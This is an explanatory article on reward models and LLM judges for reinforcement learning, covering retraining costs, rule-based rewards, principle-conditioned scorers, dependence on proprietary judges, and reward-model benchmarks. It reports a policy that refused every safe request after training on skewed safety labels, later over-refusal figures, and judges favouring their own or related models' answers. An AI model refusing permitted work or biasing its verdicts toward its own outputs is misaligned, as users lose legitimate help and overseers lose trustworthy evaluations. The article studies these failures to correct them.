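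The mix of pairs in the training data matters as much as the labels. Mu and colleagues also trained a classifier on human safety labels, and the first policy trained with it refused every safe request in their evaluation. The labels contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, because few of the pairs for safe requests included a refusal. The safety labels caused this failure even though they made up only 1% of the classifier's training data. The researchers found the error only after the reinforcement learning run. They fixed it by adding refusals as poor answers to the safe prompts and training again.

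The medical rule carries the same risk. If the answer without a warning is labelled as better in every new pair, the classifier may learn to penalise warnings about chest pain too. It may also learn to score short answers higher, since removing a warning shortens the text. The developer needs some pairs in which the answer with the warning is better, and some in which both answers are similar in length. A model can write many of these pairs by adding a warning to an existing answer or replacing a warning with other useful advice.

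Suppose 5,000 new pairs are enough. At the pace and price Liu and colleagues reported for their annotators, labelling them would take about two weeks and cost $2,500. Using specialists to decide when a warning is necessary would raise the price to $25,000. The developer then retrains the model on both the old and new pairs. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model in 30 hours on eight H100 chips, which costs $720 at $3 per chip-hour. An 8-billion-parameter model would cost a few dollars to train.

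| Method | Labels | Computing | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the judge's rubric | $300 | under $75 | 1–2 days |
| Retrain the classifier, human labels | $2,500 | $720 | 3–4 weeks |
| Retrain the classifier, specialist labels | $25,000 | $720 | 4 weeks or more |
| Retrain the classifier, AI labels | $550 | $720 | about a week |

The last row includes $300 for checking the AI labeller by hand, since its prompt needs the same testing as a judge's. Human labelling accounts for most of the extra time a classifier takes to update, so a classifier that learns from AI labels doesn't take much longer than a judge.

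After retraining, the developer checks for lost abilities by running the old and new classifiers on the same held-out pairs, grouped by subject. Counting the pairs on which they disagree is more sensitive than comparing their accuracies. If they disagree on 100 of 2,000 pairs and the new classifier is wrong on 60 of those, accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the loss is probably real. The new scores also have a different arbitrary zero and perhaps a different spread, so the old thresholds no longer apply.

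### Adding rules to an existing classifier

OpenAI found a way to add rules without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates its use of the method to the launch of GPT-4. An LLM judge estimates the probability that each of about twenty short statements about an answer is true. Examples are that it contains an apology or that it judges the user, and "disclaimer" is also on the list. The software adds these probabilities to the classifier's score:

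total reward = classifier score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the probability that a statement is true and w is its weight. To choose the weights, a model writes better and worse answers to the same prompts, and the software minimises

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer).

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the old classifier scores an answer with a needless warning 2.0 and the same answer without it 1.4, because past labellers liked warnings. The judge puts the probability of a needless warning at 0.95 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second. A weight of −1.78 on this probability lowers the first total to 0.31 and the second to 1.31, so the better answer now leads by the required 1. Fitting all the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of request were enough.

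Mu and colleagues trained three large policies and had members of their team assess the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. F1 combines the two percentages into one score.

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness classifier only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Classifier with human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
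| Helpfulness classifier plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules clearly beat the human labels, which had made the policy too cautious. The rules' lead over the helpfulness classifier on this test is small enough to be chance, but it was larger on a harder set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users. Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier not used in the training, classified 95% of answers as safe with the rules, compared with 86% with the helpfulness classifier and 99% with human labels.

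In one experiment that resembles a policy change, researchers added the rules to a classifier trained on outdated safety labels. The classifier had made the model trained with it refuse too often. With the rules added, safety improved and over-refusals fell by 10%. The method suits the medical rule well, though OpenAI says it is harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

### Putting the criterion in the classifier's input

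A principle-conditioned reward model, which reads the criterion but answers in one step, offers a middle course. For RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained such a model in September 2025, using comments that people had written about 40,821 pairs of answers. They turned the comments into training data in four steps:

1. A language model read each comment and listed the principles behind it, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". For each one, it quoted the relevant words and stated whether the answer satisfied the principle: yes, no or partially.
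2. Software discarded principles whose quotation did not match the comment. The researchers also removed "helpfulness", which is too general.
3. They dropped every "partially", because people disagree about how much that means. This removed 13.8% of the principles.
4. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned a similar one. Out of 1.2 million principles, about 100,000 survived. Merging the annotators' matching versions left 33,000 training examples.

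Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to reply "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no).

This is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No". If the model assigns 0.60 to "Yes", 0.30 to "No" and the rest to other words, the reward is log 2 = 0.69, regardless of how it divides the remaining 0.10. The formula also separates confident verdicts. When "Yes" and "No" are the only options, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 for "Yes" give rewards of 2.20 and 4.60. A reward of 0 means that "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, a natural zero that Bradley–Terry scores lack.

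Wang and colleagues' reasoning judge uses the same formula. Their software can read only the 20 most likely words, and it sets the reward to −50 if "Yes" or "No" is missing from that list. An answer that plainly satisfies the principle could therefore get −50 if "No" became too unlikely to appear. Anyone reusing this method can avoid the problem by checking which word is missing.

| Scorer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
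|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry classifier | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| One-token model, principle chosen by category | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| One-token model, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Reasoning judge, principle chosen by category | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The classifier learned from preferences over the same prompts and answers as the one-token model, so the comparison is fairly direct. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the one-token model scores 80.5 and the classifier scores 64.2. On the easiest pairs, the one-token model scores 85.5 and the classifier scores 89.2. Naming the criterion seems to help the one-token model ignore style, which is misleading in the hard pairs but useful in the easy ones.

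The researchers' choice of principles explains part of the one-token model's lead over the classifier. For RM-Bench's safety questions, they used "safety compliance" when the model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it should answer, so the principle reveals whether the right answer is a refusal. The one-token model scored 96.9 on safety this way and 92.2 with "accuracy of information", close to the classifier's 91.4. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, they used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with solving puzzles. The model scored 74.5 with that principle and 69.4 with "accuracy of information", the same as the classifier. Using "accuracy of information" for every question shrinks the overall lead from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench.

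For the medical rule, a developer could give this model a principle such as "avoidance of unrequested medical warnings" without retraining. The exception for dangerous situations may be harder to convey. More than half of the principles in the training data are single words, and none is longer than nine words, so a rule with conditions is unlike anything the model was trained on.

### Testing whether a scorer follows its criterion

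Any model that reads text can easily be given a new criterion, but its verdicts must also change to match. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to measure this, using 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a stated principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other did not. The four classifiers and one-token models scored between 87.5 and 91.6, higher than the five reasoning judges, which scored between 67.2 and 83.8.

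This is evidence against the common claim that reasoning judges adapt better to new criteria. Wang and colleagues suggest that these judges check for errors even when the principle concerns clarity, because they started from models trained to solve mathematics and coding problems. Judges that compare two answers also had to pick the better one in both orders, which lowers their scores. But NVIDIA's own reasoning judge, which scores answers separately, still reached only 83.8.

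However, the benchmark is a weak test of following instructions. The Bradley–Terry classifier is not given the principle, yet it scored 89.5, only about ten pairs behind the one-token model, and did slightly better on accuracy and on meeting the prompt's requirements. An answer that avoids a fault is usually the better answer overall, so a scorer can do well by judging general quality alone.

A better test uses pairs of answers on which two criteria conflict. Suppose one answer is cautious and long, and the other is brief but omits a risk. The first should win for caution and the second for brevity. A scorer that ignores the criterion will pick the same answer both times and get exactly half of the verdicts right. *Multi-Crit* (2025) collects such pairs for judges that read images, with a separate human preference for each criterion. *RewardAnything* (2025) includes an instruction that puts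 length ahead of correctness. The LatentGRM experiment by Yuan and colleagues provides similar evidence, because editing the criteria moved the judge's preferences in the intended direction.

A developer can build such a test for the medical rule from 100 harmless questions, each with one answer that contains a warning and one that does not. The scorer rates both answers under the new rule and again under its opposite, "every answer should include a medical warning", which takes 400 calls in total. For each question, the preferred answer should switch when the rule is reversed.

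Conflicts between criteria also cause trouble when the rubric doesn't settle them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges two answers' scores on several criteria, but not the answers. When one answer was at least as good on every criterion, or the two were equal, six open-weight, non-reasoning judges made no mistakes. But in 1,345 cases where the criteria favored different answers and the rubric set no priority, they still picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the judge. Whenever a judge picked the same answer in both presentation orders, it chose the one that won on more criteria, although the instructions expressly banned that method.

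When judges used reasoning and had an explicit rule for conflicts, they made only two errors in 9,720 judgments of this kind. They did much worse when they also had to read and score real answers. Even with the explicit rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 conflicts, and one open-weight judge did so in 25 of 29. The medical criterion should therefore state that safety comes first. It is safer still to have the judge mark each criterion separately and let software apply the weights, because the judge then never has to decide which criterion matters more.

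### When a trained classifier still does better

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight judges that read a written policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They label content for moderation rather than provide training rewards, but moderation developers also choose between a trained classifier and a judge. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. With its internal version of the judge, OpenAI can change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

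OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the judges with several policies at once, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from. The scores are low partly because the test is strict. With five policies and independent errors, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. Training a judge to read policies helps, but even the best of these models often misapplied at least one policy.

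In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, but gives no figures. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a risk is new or changing, labelled examples are scarce, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or explanations matter more than speed. The judge needs a well-written policy. When OpenAI later released ready-made policies on teenage safety, it described defining harmful content as one of developers' biggest challenges.

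The larger model fits on a single H100 chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card, so a developer could rerun a test set of a few thousand answers after each edit for a few dollars. Collecting 30,000 human labels would cost $15,000 at $0.50 each and take 10 to 15 weeks at the pace of Liu's annotators. A classifier trained on those labels might apply the medical rule more accurately, but the expense would be justified only if the rule stayed the same for long enough.

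## Relying on a proprietary judge, and the alternatives

Renting a judge gives a developer one of the strongest models available without having to buy chips or run servers. In the rule-checking test by Mu and colleagues, the largest judge was about twice as accurate as the smallest. Providers have also begun to sell models made for judging. In November 2026 Google released Gemini Decision 1, which gives yes-or-no, multiple-choice and rubric verdicts without writing any text, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. But the provider decides how long the judge stays available, what it costs, who may use it and what customers may do with its verdicts.

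### When the provider retires a version

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Once a model is retired, every request to it fails. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 61 days after the announcement and 14 months after the date in the model's version name. It doesn't plan to retire its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, before 9 November 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026, so a developer who picks it as a judge today can count on only 60 days of access.

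OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down most models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It doesn't always keep to this. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later, and it gives no reason for the shorter notice.

Even 60 days is usually enough to finish a run that has already started. But once a judge is shut down, nobody can use it to score a new policy's answers and compare them with earlier results. Some experiments in this field are reaching that point. GPT-4o wrote all the labels for the probe by Xie and colleagues. GPT-5 graded the policies in *RRC*, and Wan and colleagues tried GPT-5-Nano as one of their judges. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano shut down on 11 December 2026.

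The best remedy is for the developer to have both the old and new judges score a few thousand answers from every policy that might matter later, before the old judge is retired, and to keep the results. Some customers can also buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic preserves the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models publicly available again, but developers can't plan training around that.

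Fine-tuning a proprietary judge does not stop the provider from retiring it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 even its active fine-tuning customers will be unable to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs.

### When another model answers to the same name

Google often redirects requests instead of refusing them. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its release, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since 1 December, Google has also redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It announced the December changes four weeks ahead.

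For a training run, redirecting requests to a new judge is worse than shutting the old one down. A failed request stops the run and somebody investigates, whereas a redirected one can change the reward without any error message. If the new judge is merely stricter, GRPO subtracts out the difference. But if it overlooks more invented laws in answers to the tenant, training stops discouraging them.

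Redirection also makes published comparisons hard to reproduce. Wan and colleagues checked a cheap judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone who repeats the test with the same model names will now be comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Providers can also remove settings. Developers have long set a judge's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero to make its verdicts more repeatable. Anthropic removed this setting in the October 2026 version of its interface, and Google deprecated it in July. A developer can still measure repeatability by asking for each verdict twice, but has fewer ways to improve it. To catch an unannounced change of model, the developer should rescore the same saved answers every day of the run.

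### Prices and request limits

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The price doubled on 1 December. Google had announced when the introductory price would end, so buyers could have planned for the increase. The million-answer run with 1,000-token verdicts would have cost about $12,700 in November and $25,400 in December.

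Ordinary price changes come with short notice. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets it change prices 14 days after posting them, and Google's 2024 terms give 30 days' notice. A signed order form takes precedence over OpenAI's general agreement, so a large customer can try to fix the price there. On 15 December 2026, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon at the same rates, but the bill could still rise because Carbon may write more reasoning before each verdict.

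Request limits can corrupt the reward as well as slow training. Suppose four answers all deserve 0.8, but the provider rejects the fourth request and the training software records a 0. GRPO then gives the first three answers an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid a good answer. The software should retry the request and, if it still fails, leave that answer out of the group. Opening extra accounts to get around the limit would break OpenAI's terms.

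### Losing access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. OpenAI allows use only in countries it lists and may suspend customers who break this rule, without warning in urgent cases. Since 18 September 2026, Google has offered its remaining Gemini 2.5 models only to people who had used them before, so a new laboratory can't rerun an older team's Gemini 2.5 judge even while the model still works.

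A provider can also cut off a particular customer. According to the website AI Hackers, Anthropic withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude models in June 2025, with less than a week's notice, and revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude interface that August. Both customers made products that competed with Anthropic's. A developer in that position needs a second judge from another provider or, better, one whose weights it already holds.

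### What the provider can see

Each call to a proprietary judge sends the provider a training prompt, one or more of the policy's answers and usually the rubric. A tenant's question, for example, might include a name and an address. The provider, which may be a competitor, can also see from the calls what the developer is training its model to do. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of misusing Claude. It said it had traced some accounts to individual researchers through request metadata, and had detected one company's campaign before that company released the model it was training.

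The contract determines what the provider may do with this material. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the company may not use customers' content to improve its services unless they agree, but it may use the content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Customers must sign an addendum before sending health records covered by US privacy law. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), the company did not use data from paid services to improve its products, but it used data from free services, which human reviewers could read. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid protections even on free services.

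Paying for the service and removing personal details will be enough for many projects. In medical or legal conversations, those details often determine whether an answer is right, so a judge running on the developer's own machines is safer.

### May a developer use the verdicts as rewards?

All three companies forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. None of the clauses mentions rewards, but they may still apply to them, because rewards shape a model just as training examples do.

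OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Output includes everything the service returns, even a judge's one-word verdict. Customers own their output, but the ban still applies. A new version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, so the current wording may differ.

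The 2025 agreement makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. This seems to allow a classifier reward model trained on GPT verdicts and kept in-house. It is much less clear whether the developer may then use that classifier to train a competing chatbot, because the chatbot would still be learning indirectly from OpenAI's output. Breaking these restrictions could be expensive, because the agreement's usual ban on either side claiming indirect damages, such as lost profits, doesn't cover such breaches.

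Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" unless Anthropic approves. Its usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, appears to go further and, by ConductAtlas's summary, prohibits training any other AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorisation.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says the restrictions exist because models trained on Claude's outputs may lack its safety measures and because customers would be using Anthropic's investment to compete with it. The article leaves the scope of the ban unclear. TechFeed's copy includes a general rule against training models without written permission, while a passage quoted on Hacker News allows training models that don't compete with Anthropic's. These passages may come from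 different versions of the article.

Google's 2024 terms prohibit using its services to develop competing models and make no exception for classifiers. Google's later terms keep the ban. The table gives a plain reading of all these clauses, not a legal opinion.

| Use of the verdicts | OpenAI, 2025 agreement | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for a competing chatbot | forbidden | forbidden without approval | forbidden |
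| Rewards for a model that does not compete | allowed | get permission first | allowed |
| Labels for a classifier kept in-house | allowed | get permission first | allowed if it does not compete |
| Labels for a classifier that the developer publishes | allowed if it does not compete | get permission first | allowed if it does not compete |

OpenAI's agreement does not define "compete", though much depends on the word. Most research falls between a model that sorts a shop's support requests, which is probably allowed, and a general assistant for sale, which probably is not. *Rubricon* used a Gemini model to reward a 9-billion-parameter open-weight policy, and it is unclear whether such a policy competes with Gemini. Written permission that describes the judge, the policy and the planned release would answer the question.

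### The distillation dispute of 2026

The most prominent accusation so far involves a judge. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic calls the method legitimate in general but objects to competitors using it without permission.

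Most of the alleged activity concerned coding, tool use and reasoning. But Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and says that in some of them Claude graded answers against a rubric, supplying the rewards for training another model. Anthropic therefore treats grading answers from another laboratory's model as a form of distillation, even though that model never copies Claude's text.

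Even if all of DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges had been verdicts, they would cover only about a seventh of a run that needs 1,024,000 verdicts. They would go much further as labels for a classifier, since NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 40,500 pairs. Anthropic does not say how many of the exchanges were grading tasks or what DeepSeek did with the verdicts.

Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies, and says it has high confidence in them. Its statement doesn't include the underlying records or a response from the three companies, so outsiders can't check the account. Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of corporate law, but Anthropic alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

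The dispute matters to developers who have done nothing wrong, because a normal training run looks suspicious by Anthropic's criteria. The company looks for huge volumes of requests with "highly repetitive structures", concentrated on a narrow task, and a training run sends a rubric judge the same instructions a million times. Anthropic is also developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. It does not intend them to affect legitimate customers, but if a developer's run triggered them by mistake, the only sign might be slightly worse verdicts. This is another reason to tell the provider about a run before it starts.

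### Judges that favour their own relatives

A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. Zheng and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by comparing the win rates that human and model judges gave the same chatbots. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The researchers considered the data too limited for a firm conclusion.

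Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether LLM judges favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. They asked models to pick out their own summaries of news articles, and separately to rate summaries from several sources. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at recognising their own writing, the models' preference for it rose or fell accordingly. This suggests that recognition is part of the cause, since the fine-tuning should not have changed the ratings if the models favoured their own summaries only for being better.

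The bias also extends to a judge's students, meaning models trained on its answers. For *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained copies of one base model on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had these teachers judge the students against each other. For each pair of judges, their score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The size of the bias depends on the models. With students built on Mistral-7B, the score was about 24% for GPT-4o and Gemini but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

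Some of this bias disappears in training, because GRPO compares answers from one policy and a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. Differences within a group of answers remain. If one of eight answers sounds more like the judge, it gets a higher reward than its content deserves, and over thousands of steps the policy may come to write like the judge. A grader from the same family as the judge will then overstate the improvement, so developers should grade the finished policy with a model from a different family, or with people.

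### Depending on a provider through the labels

A classifier that runs on the developer's own machines can carry the same bias if its training labels came from a proprietary model. The best-known example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers turn the scores into preference pairs and train classifiers on them. They can run such a classifier without an OpenAI account, and OpenAI can't retire it, but it learned what a good answer is from one version of GPT-4.

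Relying on a proprietary judge becomes a problem when the criteria change and the original judge is no longer available. A newer model will apply somewhat different standards, so the classifier would be trained on inconsistent labels. Xie's probe will have this problem after January 2027, when GPT-4o is no longer available to label pairs for new criteria. A developer can prepare by having people label a few hundred of the original pairs, which provides a permanent reference for any future labeller to match.

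A developer who pays for new labels has agreed to the labeller's contract terms, but someone who downloads a public dataset may never have done so.

### Open-weight judges, with and without fine-tuning

The simplest substitute for a proprietary judge is an open-weight model with a judging prompt. In 2023 such models were poor judges. Wolfe reports in *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* that Zheng's group tried Vicuna-13B, which often failed to follow the instructions and strongly favoured answers in certain positions. Fine-tuning it on 20,000 human votes fixed much of this, but it was still a worse judge than GPT-4.

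Researchers then trained small judges on GPT-4's verdicts. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote, each for a specific rubric. On 45 rubrics, its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's. The verdicts of *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) matched GPT-4's more than 90% of the time.

These judges did much worse on data unlike their training data. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them alongside proprietary models on three sets of comparisons. Guessing would score about 50 on the first two.

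| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86.7 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 84.2 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 88.2 | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, prompted only | 86.5 | 68.3 | 59.6 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 66.6 | 49.6 | 45.3 |
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion parameters | 69.5 | 52.4 | 63.1 |
| Prometheus 2, 8 × 7 billion parameters | 74.5 | 57.4 | 68.5 |
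| CompassJudger-32B | 83.8 | 69.4 | 80.7 |
| Think-J-32B | 90.5 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

JudgeLM did no better than guessing on RM-Bench. A general-purpose Qwen model with no judge training beat it on every test set and matched GPT-4o on the first two, though not on Auto-J. A developer who wants an open-weight judge should therefore start with a recent general-purpose model and fine-tune it only if testing shows a weakness.

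Think-J improves on the Qwen model it started from by 4 points on RewardBench, 11.5 on RM-Bench and 16 on Auto-J. Huang and colleagues first selected 707 difficult, varied preference pairs from 10,000 and had DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, write out its reasoning for each. After fine-tuning the judge on these, they trained it further on human preference pairs, using one of two methods. In the first, a second model wrote reasoning that led to the opposite verdict, and the judge learned to prefer the reasoning with the correct verdict. In the second, the judge was trained with GRPO and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and −0.5 for a badly formatted one. It could also receive a reward for estimating how much better the preferred answer was. The printed formula for this extra reward measures the size of the error, so anyone implementing it needs to give it a negative weight.

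The first step, training on the 707 examples, is cheap and improves scores on its own. It raised a small Llama model's RewardBench score from 68.8 to 76.5 and a small Qwen model's from 77.4 to 80.0. This training amounts to distillation from an open-weight judge, DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows it. More data did not always help, since training to give immediate verdicts on about 10,000 pairs lowered the Llama model's score to 54.6 but raised the Qwen model's to 83.5.

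Huang and colleagues describe Think-J-32B as the best judge on all three sets, but CompassJudger scored higher on Auto-J. They also report whichever training method did better, which slightly favours their judge. Think-J's lead over a classifier trained on the same data was 8 points with the small Qwen model but only 0.2 with the Llama model, well within the margin of error.

The proprietary models in the table date from 2024, so the results don't show that open-weight judges match today's best proprietary models. More recent results are mixed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard-120b slightly outscored the much larger GPT-5 Thinking at applying several moderation policies at once. But in the test of conflicting criteria by Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly declared a winner much less often than one open-weight judge did. An open-weight judge seems good enough for a narrow task with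 clear criteria, especially after some training, but complicated rubrics may still justify paying for a proprietary one.

Holding a judge's weights doesn't guarantee independence from other companies' models. If Anthropic's account is accurate, DeepSeek used Claude's verdicts in its own work, and a judge trained on a later DeepSeek model's outputs may inherit some of Claude's preferences.

### Panels of smaller judges

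Several small judges can vote in place of one large one. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues combined Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which come from three companies. The panel agreed with human judgments more closely than GPT-4 did, showed less bias towards any one model family, and cost less than a seventh as much. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R.

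Voting helps because judges from different model families make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they always err together. The majority would probably be closer to 80% if all three were trained on GPT-4's labels.

A panel of three yes-or-no judges also breaks some ties, because averaging their verdicts allows rewards of 1/3 and 2/3 as well as 0 and 1. At the earlier price of $174 per judge, scoring the million-answer run with three self-hosted 8-billion-parameter judges would cost about $520.

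A panel of judges accessed through providers' services is more exposed to model retirement than a single such judge, because each model has its own retirement schedule. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, a member of Verga's panel, in April 2026, so nobody can now assemble that panel through Anthropic's own service. A panel of downloaded models avoids this problem.

### Preparing for a change of judge

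A developer who decides to rent can make a later change of judge much less disruptive by doing four things before training starts.

1. Pin the version. Request a specific model by its full name, never an alias such as "latest", and check that its earliest retirement date falls after the planned end of the run. Because Google redirects old names, the software should also record which model each response came from, where the provider reports it.

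2. Log every verdict, together with the prompt, the answer, the rubric version, the settings and the time. At about 2,200 tokens per call, a million verdicts take up roughly 9 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. With this log, the developer can recalculate the rewards under different weights or find the day on which the judge changed.

3. Keep a fixed test set and rescore it daily. Suppose the judge repeats its own verdicts 96% of the time. Out of 500 saved verdicts, about 20 will differ on a normal day, and more than 33 almost never will. If a new model agrees with the old one on only 91%, about 45 will differ, and an alarm set at 33 will catch the change on the first day about 96% of the time. Each check costs less than $10, even at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's old prices.

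4. Qualify a second judge, preferably an open-weight one whose weights are already on the developer's disks. Both judges score eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and the developer counts how often they put two answers to the same prompt in the same order. Under GRPO, this matters more than whether their average scores match. If the first judge agrees with itself on 90% of pairs and with the second on 86%, the run can probably continue after a switch. If they agree on only 70%, the developer should read the disagreements and adjust the second judge's prompt while the first is still available for comparison.

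## Testing a scorer's accuracy before it is used

Developers can compare candidate scorers before paying for a training run. They need prompts with two or more answers each, and labels that identify the best answer. Each scorer ranks the answers without access to the labels, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it ranks the best answer first. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy with two answers and 25% with four. Several public benchmarks use this method and differ mainly in where the wrong answers come from.

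### What the benchmarks contain

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It contains 2,985 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, covering ordinary chat (358), trick questions and subtly different instructions (456), safety (740), and maths and code (1,431). In much of the chat section, the better answer came from a stronger model than the worse one. The maths pairs each contain a reference solution and a faulty solution written by a model. A scorer can therefore often pick the right answer by recognising who wrote it.

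*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes the right answer harder to identify by using GPT-4o to write both the right and wrong answers to most of its 1,327 prompts. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer is more elaborate in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. One reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

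*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can pick the correct answer to difficult questions. It has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, one right and one wrong, on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The questions are ones that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once in several attempts. A judge compares each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its choice changes. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, while a classifier with random scores would get 50%, because its scores don't depend on the order. This puts judges at a disadvantage in the published comparison with classifiers.

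*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which has two parts. The first is 16,038 human votes between chatbot answers, taken from the website Chatbot Arena. The second is 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses sampled from a single model.

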